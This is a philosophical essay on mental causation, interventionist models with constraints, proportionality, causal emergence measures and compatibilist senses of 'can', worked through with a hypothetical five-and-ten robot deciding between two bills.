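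Weslake finds the same reasoning in Sober's work on probability. Suppose a cause has to raise the probability of its effect E against some fixed background. If the background includes P, then M is certain, and the probability of E given P without M is 0/0, which is undefined. The robot's calculation gave the same fraction for an act to which it assigned probability zero. Sober concludes that P does not belong in the background. This is a reason for the exemption that does not depend on wanting mental states to be causes, so the charge that the exemption is ad hoc looks weak.

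Ohmura and colleagues propose an account that does without the exemption. They describe a system with several functions of its physical state, in which a feedback loop adjusts the state until it satisfies an equation built from some of those functions. The higher-level cause is a change in which functions the equation uses, and in what order. In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) say that one can intervene on this selection while holding fixed the lower-level dynamics and the supervenience relations. But the physical state can still change when the dynamics are fixed. A chip has to store the selection somewhere, so changing the selection changes some voltages, and Baumgartner's argument can then be applied to those voltages. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) try to avoid the problem by making supervenience probabilistic,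 but this helps little with a register whose voltages determine its contents.

Weslake also finds a problem that his own version does not solve. On many theories, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so the state of the brain fixes M only together with facts about the environment. One can then change M by changing the brain while holding the environment fixed, which changes behaviour, or by changing the environment while holding the brain fixed, which does not. Interventionism counts M as a cause because one suitable model is enough. A pocket calculator has the same structure. What its display means depends on its circuits and on how people interpret the symbols, and changing the meaning by changing the circuits may well change the output. By the same rule, the meaning would be a cause of the output, which Weslake thinks is clearly false. He can't reject every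 case with this structure, because the same structure appears when air causes a struck match to light, even though only the oxygen matters.

The robot's case is similar to the calculator's. An engineer could make the pattern in the robot's register mean "five" by rewriting the manual, but the arm would still go to the ten. Rewriting the manual would change what the robot's state means, but this is obviously not the change the robot has in mind when it considers taking the five.

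### Raising total cholesterol by 20

Even when it is legitimate to change a state together with its base, there is usually more than one way to do it. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used cholesterol to make this point in 2004. Blood contains low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which protects against it. Leaving aside a smaller third component,

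total = LDL + HDL

Take a patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70, so that the total is 190, and suppose for illustration that the risk of heart disease follows a score of LDL − HDL. The patient's score is 50. Now raise the total by 20:

| What rises | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL by 20 | 140 | 70 | 210 | 70 |
| HDL by 20 | 120 | 90 | 210 | 30 |
| Each by 10 | 130 | 80 | 210 | 50 |

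The instruction "raise total cholesterol by 20" can increase the risk of heart disease, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention *ambiguous*. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers once put patients on different diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some experiments found that a higher total reduced heart disease and others found that it increased it, because different diets can raise different components. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but no causal model containing only those two variables correctly predicts the effects of a given set of interventions, whichever way the arrow between them points.

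Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, excludes ambiguous cases by requiring that all, or almost all, the ways of realising a value of X have the same effect on Y. Countless arrangements of a gas's molecules give it the same temperature, and nearly all of them produce the same pressure, so temperature can be a cause of pressure. Total cholesterol fails the requirement as a cause of heart disease. Weslake notes that the requirement has a drawback, because air seems to fail it too as a cause of a match lighting. Removing the oxygen from the air stops the match lighting, while removing some other component may make no difference.

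### Models with linked variables

An ordinary causal model cannot contain total cholesterol along with both LDL and HDL, because it lets one set all three to any values. Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, since the parts add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) solves this by adding a list of permitted combinations of values to the usual variables and equations. Here the list contains every combination in which the total equals the sum of LDL and HDL. To find the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equations for the variables being set, as in an ordinary model, and then looks for permitted combinations that satisfy the resulting equations.

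Often, no permitted combination of values is consistent with an intervention. Suppose a model gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or more. The weather has set the temperature to 35°C, which is 95°F. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the equation for Celsius still sets it to 35, and the model does not permit 104°F and 35°C together. Every statement about the intervention's effects is then vacuously true, including "the patient is fine". To prevent this, Beckers and colleagues add an operation that *disconnects* a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints limit it. With Celsius disconnected, setting Fahrenheit to 104 forces Celsius to 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

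In the cholesterol example, whether the intervention is ambiguous depends on what we disconnect. If LDL and HDL both keep their equations, setting the total to 210 has no solution. If we disconnect only LDL, the one solution is that LDL rises to 140. If we disconnect only HDL, HDL rises to 90 instead. If we disconnect both, there are many solutions, which is the formal counterpart of an ambiguous intervention. A statement is true of such an intervention only if it holds in every solution. "The total is 210" does, but neither "the risk goes up" nor "the risk goes down" does.

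Beckers and colleagues use a moving point to show that one instruction can describe several different changes. Suppose the point is at x = 3, y = 4, so that its distance from the origin is 5, and we set x to 4. If we keep y fixed, the point moves to (4, 4). If we keep its direction from the origin fixed, it moves to about (4, 5.33), and if we keep its distance fixed, it moves to (4, 3). All three changes set x to 4, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer one, so the modeller has to choose.

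### Setting the robot's choice to five

Suppose that, to guard against stray particles, the robot's chip stores the result of the comparison in three registers instead of one, and the arm follows the majority. The second machine reads only the first register. The equations say that each register copies the comparison, the arm follows the choice, and the second machine's reading copies the first register. The constraint is that the choice equals the majority of the three registers. All three actually hold "ten". The effect of do(choice = five) depends on what the designer disconnects:

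| Registers disconnected | Solutions | Arm goes to | Second machine reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only one | None | Undefined | Undefined |
| Second and third | One | Five | "Ten" |
| First and one other | One | Five | "Five" |
| All three | Four | Five | "Five" in three, "ten" in one |

Without the exemption for physical bases, only the top row would be allowed for the robot, and there the choice can't change because nothing else may change with it. Woodward's amendment permits all the other rows. Under his requirement about realisation, the choice qualifies as a cause of the arm's movement, because the arm goes to the five in every solution. Some philosophers would add that the choice is a better candidate than any particular pattern of voltages, since the pattern contains detail that makes no difference to the arm. However, the choice is not a well-defined cause of what the second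 machine reads.

This kind of intervention passes most of this reference's four tests. It covers the option the robot won't take, because replacing an equation doesn't require dividing by the probability of the act. The robot can compute the result from its own wiring diagram. The intervention also doesn't treat a healthy battery as a result of the choice, since setting the choice cuts it off from its normal causes and leaves the battery as it was. But it doesn't specify what else changes with the act, and this can reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose the second machine hands over an extra ten dollars whenever it reads "five". Taking the ten is worth 10 dollars. Taking the five is worth 15 dollars if the first register changes along with the choice, and 5 dollars if it does not.

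Averaging over the four solutions would require a probability for each, and the model doesn't include any. A designer could instead stipulate that all three registers change together, as they would if the comparison had come out the other way. This is sensible, but it amounts to intervening on the comparison, which also has a physical base that could differ in many ways. The designer could go back further and change the program, but would then have to decide whether other machines that run or read the same program change with it. The designer also can't go back indefinitely because, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl has remarked, if a model includes the whole universe, there is nothing outside it that could intervene.

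## At which level of description is the cause?

If the robot's evaluation can't change unless its voltages change too, an intervention that moves the arm to the other bill changes both. Some philosophers think only one has the right amount of detail to be the cause of the movement, and that it is usually the evaluation. If they are right, Kim's argument can be reversed, so that the mental state excludes its physical base as the cause. Their view would also give a designer a rule for how finely to describe a robot's options.

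In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks only at red things. It pecks at a scarlet paint chip. The chip's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's principle its being red did not cause the peck. Yet naming scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. Here the proportional cause is the chip's being red, because "coloured" has too little detail and "scarlet" has too much.

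### When the evaluation excludes the voltages

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. With > standing for the counterfactual as before, M makes a difference to B if and only if both of these hold:

- M > B
- not-M > not-B

Suppose a drug cures an illness only at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" passes the test. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient might have taken 200 mg instead and still recovered.

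On David Lewis's standard account, a counterfactual is true if, among the possibilities where its "if" part holds, its "then" part holds in those most similar to the actual world. Lewis thought that nothing is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself, so M > B is automatically true whenever M and B both happen. List and Menzies instead treat possibilities that differ from the actual world only in unimportant ways as equally close to it. One of their reasons concerns choice. "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply that tea with sugar and castor oil would taste sweet, and this should not depend on whether I am going to add the sugar. People who are still deciding don't know which of their "if" clauses will come true. The five-and-ten robot, by contrast, may know that it will take the ten, but its reasoning about the ten should still not become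 trivial.

Let M make a difference to B, and let P be M's physical base on this occasion. Their proof that M can exclude P goes as follows.

1. The nearest possibilities with P are among the nearest with M, and B occurs in all of those. So P > B is true.
2. For P to make a difference as well, B must be absent from every nearest possibility without P.
3. Some of these possibilities may lack M too. B is absent from them, because M makes a difference to B.
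4. In the rest, M is present with a different base. If B occurs in even one of them, not-P > not-B is false and P makes no difference to B.

So M excludes P exactly when M makes a difference to B and B would still occur in some nearest case where M had a base other than P. List and Menzies call this relation between M and B *realization-insensitive*, and they call the exclusion of P *downward exclusion*.

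Digital circuits are built so that small differences in voltage don't change what they do. Suppose a cell in the robot's register stands at 0.91 volts, and the chip treats anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. If the cell had not been at exactly 0.91 volts, it would have been at 0.90 or 0.92, and the arm would still have gone to the ten. So the evaluation makes a difference to the arm, but the exact voltage doesn't. List and Menzies's example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, where researchers recorded from neurons in monkeys and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. The signals that encoded an intention were average firing rates, and many patterns of individual firings produce the same average. If the monkey would have made the same reach with a different pattern, then its intention made the difference, rather than the exact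 pattern.

A lower-level property can also exclude a higher-level one. If a trainer teaches the pigeon to peck only at scarlet, being scarlet, rather than being red, makes a difference to whether it pecks. Both levels can make a difference when any small change in the base would remove the effect. Which case holds is an empirical question, and the answer can vary between effects in the same machine. If the second machine has a voltmeter and prints "0.91", the exact voltage makes a difference to the printout and the evaluation does not.

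### Some interventions or all of them

Woodward rejects downward exclusion. He requires only that *some* intervention on the cause would change the effect, as Marras and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*. Repainting the scarlet chip green stops the pecking, so being scarlet and being red are both causes. List and Menzies in effect require that *every* nearest way of removing the scarlet would stop the pecking. Repainting the chip crimson would not, so being scarlet fails their test. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward traces his differences with Menzies partly to the semantics of counterfactuals.

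Marras and Yli-Vakkuri side with Woodward and treat proportionality as a condition on good explanations. For example, "The cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" may be true, but it explains nothing. They also point out that downward exclusion conflicts with causal closure, because if it held, the robot's arm could move without any physical cause at the time of the evaluation. List and Menzies can reply that the voltages are still *sufficient* for the movement, even if they did not make the difference to it. This seems enough to preserve what most people want from closure, that physics has no gaps for the mind to fill.

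A more damaging objection is that the test seems to make ordinary causal claims false. Socrates drank hemlock and died. He would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so drinking hemlock appears too specific to be the cause. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald answers that proportionality is relative to the alternatives under consideration. Drinking the hemlock passes the test if the only alternative was not taking it at all. The critics reply that people agree on what caused Socrates' death without knowing what the alternatives were. McDonald thinks that listeners fill these in, as they do in any conversation.

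McDonald responds similarly to an objection by Laura Franklin-Hall, which uses a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Every change in this variable changes whether the pigeon pecks, so it appears to be just as proportional as "red or not red". McDonald replies that the values of a variable must be *exhaustive*, covering every relevant possibility, and *exclusive*, so that no two can hold at once. An ordinary paint chip might be beige, so the scarlet/cyan variable is not exhaustive and is ruled out. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable is exhaustive and being scarlet is a proportional cause.

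This reply preserves the ordinary claims, but it means accepting that the level of the cause depends on a list of alternatives that must come from somewhere else. List and Menzies similarly concede that their verdict on the pigeon assumes that a chip that wasn't scarlet would have been another shade of red. Someone explaining a past event can usually take the alternatives from the context. The robot is trying to work out what the alternatives are, and it can't use proportionality to do this because proportionality takes them as given.

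List and Menzies also set aside cases with a backup cause. Suppose the robot has a safety circuit that sends the arm to the ten whenever the evaluation fails to do so. The evaluation favours the ten and moves the arm as usual. It plainly caused the movement, but it fails the test because the arm would have gone to the ten without it. The test still gives the right answer as a guide to choosing. This robot cannot get the five by evaluating the bills differently, so it would be a mistake to credit its evaluation with the outcome.

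### Measuring the levels

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. His measure, *effective information*, is the amount that setting a system's present state tells an experimenter about its next state. The experimenter sets every state equally often. Writing H for uncertainty in bits,

effective information = H(next state) − H(next state | state set)

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a system that stays in one state if it starts there, and otherwise moves at random among the other states. In the four-state version, states 1 to 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always leads to itself.

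At the fine level, the experimenter sets each state with probability 1/4. The next state is 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the same goes for 2 and 3. State 4 also follows with probability 1/4. So H(next state) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After setting state 1, 2 or 3, the experimenter is still uncertain between three states, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. After setting state 4 there is no uncertainty. The average is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, and

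2 − 1.189 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The experimenter sets each with probability 1/2, so H(next state) is 1 bit. No uncertainty about the next state remains after either setting, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This coarse description scores higher than the four-state description, and Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. He compares it to an error-correcting code, which gets a message reliably through a noisy channel.

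The robot's program has no noise, but grouping states can still raise the score when several states have the same effect. The published version, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), gives a deterministic system in which states 1 to 3 all lead to state 1 and state 4 leads to itself. This system also scores 0.81 bits at the fine level and 1 bit at the coarse one. A circuit that outputs the larger of two numbers similarly gives the same output for many different inputs. But Comolatti and Hoel say in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that the fine level generally scores higher when its dynamics involve no uncertainty, so a designer can't assume that grouping will help.

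The extra 0.19 bits in the random example comes entirely from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. At the fine level, the experimenter sets one of states 1 to 3 three-quarters of the time. At the coarse level, the experimenter sets A only half the time. If A kept its three-quarters, the coarse score would be

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

which equals the fine score. Conversely, setting state 4 half the time and each of the others one time in six raises the fine score to 1 bit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), report the complaint that no evidence favours setting every state equally often. They also report Dewhurst's view that Hoel has described a kind of causal explanation rather than new causal powers. The arithmetic supports both criticisms.

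### What "Causal Emergence 2.0" changed

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1. For a description with n states,

- determinism = 1 − H(next state | state set) / log₂ n
- specificity = H(next state) / log₂ n
- score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one other, and specificity is high when different states have different effects. Hoel then moves from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each with what it adds to the score. For the four-state system, one such path gives:

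| Description | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, 3, 4 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1, 2, 3}, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The original theory assigned causation to a single level. In the example, the coarse description would have excluded the fine one, which reverses Kim's argument. Hoel now considers that result counterintuitive. In the new version, higher levels add to the lowest level's causal contribution without cancelling it, so the fine description keeps its 0.41. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the method from one path to every possible grouping and find that most groupings add nothing. In a system of five states, only five of the 52 descriptions add anything.

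Hoel still recommends setting states equally often, but says that gains no longer depend on it. This holds in the example: if A keeps its three-quarters, the coarse description scores 0.81 and the fine one 0.41. But both still convey the same 0.81 bits about the next state. The coarse description scores higher because the formula divides by the most that a description of its size could convey, which is 1 bit for two states and 2 bits for four. The new score therefore measures how efficiently a description uses its states. That is useful for choosing variables, but a higher score is weak evidence that the higher level has causal powers of its own.

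Grouping fine states into coarser ones adds nothing if each fine state has exactly one successor and no two have the same successor. The exact states of a closed universe would meet this condition if its laws and present state fixed both its future and its past. Hoel replies that causation disappears at every level in a model of the whole universe, for the reason Pearl gave.

### Choosing the robot's option variables

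Proportionality gives a designer a good reason to list the robot's options as "take the five" and "take the ten" rather than as exact motor torques. Many slightly different torques bring the arm to the same bill, and a robot that treated each as a separate option would have to make a huge number of comparisons, most of them useless. The designer can accept this without settling whether the voltages also count as causes, or whether List is right to use levels to argue that a determined agent could do otherwise. The designer can also check the list against McDonald's requirements. If the arm can jam, "take the five" and "take the ten" are not exhaustive, and the robot needs a third value for taking neither.

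The right amount of detail depends on what the robot wants. If a tight grip tears the bill, the options have to include grip strength. Hoel's measures leave out such preferences because they depend only on how states lead to one another. In one of his examples, seven of eight states have different chances of leading to one another, yet a description that groups all seven together scores 1 bit, while the full description scores 0.81. Suppose an agent wins a prize if the system's next state is state 2. Setting the system to state 2 gives the agent a 3/7 chance of winning and setting it to state 4 gives no chance, but the higher-scoring description treats these as the same act. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) calls the related measure it uses "extrinsic" and "experimenter-centric". An outside observer may learn most from a description that leaves out a difference the agent cares about.

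Choosing the right amount of detail doesn't settle *where* the robot should imagine a change when it considers acting differently. The result of the comparison, the contents of the register and the direction of the arm all correlate perfectly with which bill the robot gets. Each is proportional to that outcome, so proportionality gives no reason to change one rather than another, even though the second machine reads only the register.

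The three-register version of the robot has the same problem. If nearness depends on how many registers change, the nearest ways for the choice to be "five" change two of them. The second machine reads the first register, which is in two of the three possible pairs. Because the reading changes in only some of the nearest cases, the choice makes no difference to it by List and Menzies's test. But it would be wrong to conclude that the reading would stay the same.

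The same question arises when a copy of the robot runs on a different chip. "Take the ten" can describe a change in one robot's arm or a change in the program that both robots share. This ambiguity remains even if a designer can say which physical processes run the same program, which is itself a hard problem for neural networks.

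## What it means that a determined agent could do otherwise

A list of options that includes "take the five" implies that the robot could take the five. But if its program and the laws of physics guarantee that it will take the ten, it is hard to see in what sense it could take the five. Philosophers have long disputed the same point about people. Compatibilists, who think free choice is consistent with determinism, have offered several definitions of "can" under which a determined agent can do otherwise. A designer needs to know whether each definition gives the robot the right list of options, and whether it also specifies what would follow from each option.

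### The consequence argument

The best-known argument against compatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. The distant past and the laws of nature are not up to us. If determinism is true, they together entail everything we do, so nothing we do is up to us either. *No Easy Compatibilism* sets out the formal version. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody has ever had any choice about it. Let P describe the world before there were people, L state the laws, and Q report some human act.

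1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, so is Q. (This is determinism.)
2. So N(if P, then if L, then Q), because nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
3. NP, because the past is fixed.
4. So N(if L, then Q), by the rule that Np and N(if p, then q) together give Nq.
5. NL, because the laws are fixed.
6. So NQ, by the same rule.

McKay and Johnson found a counterexample to the rule in line 4, and van Inwagen revised the argument in response. Compatibilists more often reject a premise. Barry Loewer rejects the one about the past, and David Lewis rejects the one about the laws.

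A similar argument applies to the five-and-ten robot even if the universe is not deterministic. Let P describe the robot's program and camera input, and let L be the claim that the chip works as designed. Together, P and L entail that the arm goes to the ten, and the robot chose neither P nor L.

Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, argues that the consequence argument rules out only one kind of possibility. On this view, an act is possible if it is consistent with the facts we hold fixed. The consequence argument holds fixed all the laws and a complete past state of the world. Philosophers call possibility relative to these facts "all-in" possibility, and some treat it as the only real kind. Knowles replies that holding more facts fixed only brings "possible" closer to "actual". If we held the future fixed as well, nothing would be possible except what happens, whether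 or not determinism is true.

Compatibilists can therefore hold only some facts fixed, provided they have a reason for leaving out the others. Knowles adds that the reason can't just be ignorance of those other facts, because nobody's freedom should depend on what they don't know. A robot's designer can be less strict, because the robot needs a list of options to compare, and the list may serve that purpose even if having those options would not make anyone morally responsible.

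### "It would if it chose to"

The oldest compatibilist definition goes back to David Hume:

- An agent can do A if and only if it would do A if it chose to.

For the robot, choosing the five would mean having "five" in the register. The arm follows the register, so if the register held "five", the arm would go to the five. This means the robot can take the five. If someone bolts the arm to the table, that conditional becomes false and the robot can't take either bill. Both conclusions hold whether or not the robot is deterministic, because the conditional is about a value the register doesn't actually hold.

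The standard objection is that the agent may be unable to choose that way. Knowles imagines a hypnotist who makes someone not want to go for a walk. This person would go if they wanted to, but they are not free to want to. Similarly, suppose a fault keeps "ten" in a robot's register whatever the comparison sends. The arm would still go to the five if the register held "five", so by the definition the robot can take the five.

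A defender could add that the agent must also be able to *choose* A. Applying the definition again gives "it would choose A if it chose to choose A", which raises the same question about the second choice. The defender could instead say that the robot's register would hold "five" if the comparison favoured the five. But with these two bills on the table, the comparison can't favour the five even when the robot is working perfectly.

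The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know whether the hypnotist's victim is free. It matters less to a designer, who can use the conditional to check which movements depend on the register. The designer's problem is that the conditional covers only the step from the choice to the act. It leaves out what happens once the arm reaches the five, and what the second machine has read by then. It is also a counterfactual, so using it requires already knowing what to keep fixed when we suppose that the register holds "five".

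### Cutting the agent's output lines

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, faced the problem as engineers. They wanted a program that chooses by comparing the results of the actions it can perform, and they wanted it to do this "without denying that it is a deterministic machine." They describe the world as a set of connected automata, which are simple machines that change state in steps. An automaton's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what automaton p can do, we disconnect all the lines coming out of p and replace them with inputs that we control. Then:

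- p can bring about a condition if and only if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make the condition true.

Their example has three automata, all of which start in state 0. Automaton 1 sends automaton 2 the signal 2 at the first step and the signal 1 at every later step. Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 plus twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 3 stays in state 0 and always sends 0.

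| State of automaton 2 | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System left alone | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton 1's line cut, and 1 sent at each step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If we don't intervene, automaton 2 is never in state 1. Automaton 1 can put it in state 1, because sending the signal 1 at the first step would do so. Automaton 3 can't, because whatever we send on its line, the signal 2 still arrives from automaton 1. Automaton 2 then jumps to at least state 2, and its state never decreases. It is therefore true of the same deterministic system that automaton 2 will never be in state 1 and that automaton 1 can put it there.

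This operation changes a circuit as an intervention changes a causal model, so, unlike the conditional definition, it also lets us work out what would follow. The second row of the table gives a complete forecast for automaton 2 under signals that automaton 1 will never send. McCarthy and Hayes explain "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit" in the same way. We imagine cutting the nerves leading from the speaker's head and sending the signals for striking, then work out whether the match lights. They expected a program to use such sentences to learn from its mistakes.

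They justify using this "can" inside a reasoning program by saying that the program hasn't yet computed what it will do. That reason doesn't apply to the five-and-ten robot, which has already deduced that it will take the ten. The definition still works for the robot because the cut removes the robot's own rule from the model, and nothing left in the model contradicts the supposition that the arm goes to the five.

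Some systems also receive signals from outside, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two definitions of what an agent in such a system can do, without saying which is better. Suppose somebody outside the system decides which bill goes on the left. Under the first definition, the robot can get the ten only if a single sequence of movements would get it wherever it lies. No such sequence exists, so the robot can't get it. Under the second, the robot can get the ten if some automaton in its place would, and an automaton that looked at the bills first would. What an agent can do then depends on its position in the system, regardless of what happens inside it.

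### Where to make the cut

McCarthy and Hayes found this last result odd, so they tried making the cut in different places. If we cut at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some motion of the joints would achieve it. If we cut where the nerves meet the muscles, the person's muscles are too weak for the jump, but anyone can ride a unicycle, because suitable nerve signals would do it. If we cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, a person who doesn't know the President's private telephone number can't dial it. Each cut gives a narrower sense of "can". The series ends with a sense in which people can do only what they actually do, which McCarthy and Hayes called superfluous. They thought it was a mistake to look for a single best sense.

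The variety is harmless in everyday speech, because "can he fit through the hole?" and "can he ride a unicycle?" are different questions, but it isn't harmless for a robot that is about to act. Suppose again that the second machine hands over an extra ten dollars whenever it reads "five" in the robot's register.

| Lines the designer cuts | Taking the ten is worth | Taking the five is worth |
|---|---|---|
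| The lines to the motor only | $10 | $5 |
| Every line out of the robot, including the one the second machine reads | $10 or $20 | $5 or $15 |
| The line from the comparison to the register | $10 | $15 |

The robot should take the ten under the first cut, where the register still holds "ten", and the five under the third, where the register changes along with the arm. The second row follows McCarthy and Hayes's definition exactly, since they replace every output line with a separate input. It implies that the robot can take the ten while the second machine reads "five", for a total of 20 dollars. No choice this robot makes would have that result, because a single register controls both lines. Making a cut does determine what follows from each act, but it passes the test about what else changes only if the designer has already chosen the right place to cut.

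In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to a colleague, McCarthy (1984) kept the analysis from the 1969 paper but admitted that the paper had not made clear how many automaton systems the different uses of "can" require. He thought philosophers discuss "could have" more than "can" because of their interest in praise and blame. A robot mostly needs to work out what it can do next, and he thought one could study that problem without settling who deserves praise or blame.

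The designer also has to decide which part of the world is the agent. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so gets different answers about what can cause what. The first Martian can point out that after the meeting the heads will stop interacting with each other but will go on interacting with their own bodies. A counting argument also supports the first Martian. Of all the automata with a given number of states, only a few split into two parts that exchange few signals compared with the number of states in each part, and an automaton that does is very unlikely to have a second, essentially different split of the same kind. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things is objective. Their argument is good for people in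 a room but weaker for a robot whose registers other machines can read, because every probe adds signals across the boundary.

Pearl concludes that causation disappears from a model of the whole universe, because nobody is left outside to manipulate anything. He says scientists find causes because they study a part of the world and treat the rest as background. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), similarly holds that causes appear only when we treat a subsystem as open, with inputs that could vary. In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, the cut turns a closed system with one future into an open system with many. So a robot can accept that the complete state of the world entails its act and still have options, as long as it ranks them with a model that leaves out its own workings. Pearl and Ismael explain why it needs such a model, but not which of the three cuts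 in the table would produce the right one.

Knowles reaches a similar definition from the debate about free will:

- An act is open to an agent if and only if it is possible given the laws and everything about the situation except the agent's own will.

A person's will here includes desires, values and intentions. When Freddy goes to an ice cream van, the flavours on sale determine his options, and his tastes determine which one he picks. On this account the hypnotist is part of the external situation and rules out the walk, so the objection to the conditional definition doesn't apply. The account also explains why "anyone would have done the same in my place" is an excuse, while "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" is close to a confession. But Knowles holds the external facts fixed down to the micro-level, which causes a problem once another machine has looked inside the agent.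 If that machine has already read "ten" and can't misread, its reading is an external fact consistent with only one act, so the robot has no other option.

### Planners that label their own actions

A program can use a model that omits its own workings without containing any theory of free will. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains "could" with a simple planning algorithm. The planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It labels the starting state "reachable", then every state that some action leads to from there, and so on until it reaches the goal. If you can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, then Berkeley is reachable. The planner has to treat its own basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search.

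Yudkowsky suggests that people have a planner of this kind, and that we experience its "reachable" label as being able to do something. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action except one should be labeled "impossible", which conflicts with the labels that planning needs. Yudkowsky thinks there is no real conflict. A decision algorithm has to work out the results of outputs it will never give, and a programmer can't skip this work by having it print the only output it could give, because finding that output *is* the computation. So "I could jump off the cliff" can be true in the sense of "reachable" even if my brain would never choose to jump, which makes it physically impossible that I will. Yudkowsky accepts here what critics of the conditional definition find absurd. This seems right as an account of a label in a search, and such an account doesn't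 have to settle whether the hypnotist's victim is free.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, puts the same idea into logic. Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if the agent did a in situation s. The agent's decision is then

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

and a further formula says that the agent does what it chooses. The theory of results is non-deterministic, since it gives an outcome for each action without saying which one occurs. The rule for choosing makes the whole theory deterministic. In McCarthy's example, greedy John would have two million dollars after one action and one million after the other, and the formulas entail that he performs the first.

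The five-and-ten robot could use these formulas with "has five dollars" and "has ten dollars" as the two results. Its certainty that it will take the ten would not disrupt its reasoning, because Result(take the five, s), unlike a plain logical conditional, has the same value whether or not the robot takes the five.

However, someone has to write that value in. McCarthy gives John's two results as axioms, and Yudkowsky's planner starts with a table of what each action leads to. McCarthy acknowledged that a result is only an approximate state of the world, which the agent uses for deciding, and that inventing the right kind of approximation is part of the problem of building human-level AI. Both accounts explain how a deterministic machine can use action counterfactuals without contradicting itself, but not what makes a counterfactual correct. If the designer enters "the second machine pays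 nothing extra" as a result of taking the five, the planner will rank the options on that basis even if the entry is wrong.

### One agent-level state, two possible futures

Christian List wants more than a useful label. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, rejects the conditional definition as a watered-down kind of freedom and argues that people with deterministic brains really do have several courses of action open to them. His account depends on levels of description. Suppose that a person in a kitchen is deciding between tea and coffee, and that the laws allow four physical histories:

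| History | Physical state at 8:00 | Agent-level state at 8:00 | Physical state at 8:01 | Agent-level state at 8:01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Deciding | e | Making tea |
| 2 | b | Deciding | f | Making tea |
| 3 | c | Deciding | g | Making coffee |
| 4 | d | Deciding | h | Making coffee |

At the physical level, each state has exactly one successor: a leads to e, b to f, c to g and d to h. An agent-level state is a set of physical states that all count as the same from the point of view of psychology. The state "deciding" is the set {a, b, c, d}. Two of its members lead to tea and two to coffee, so "deciding" has two possible successors. List's definition can be put like this:

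- An agent in a given agent-level state can do A if and only if at least one physically possible history passes through that state and continues with A.

The table contains no randomness, and supervenience holds because any two rows that differ at the agent level also differ physically. Wright (2022) criticizes List in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* but grants that such a model shows how higher-level indeterminism can rest on lower-level determinism.

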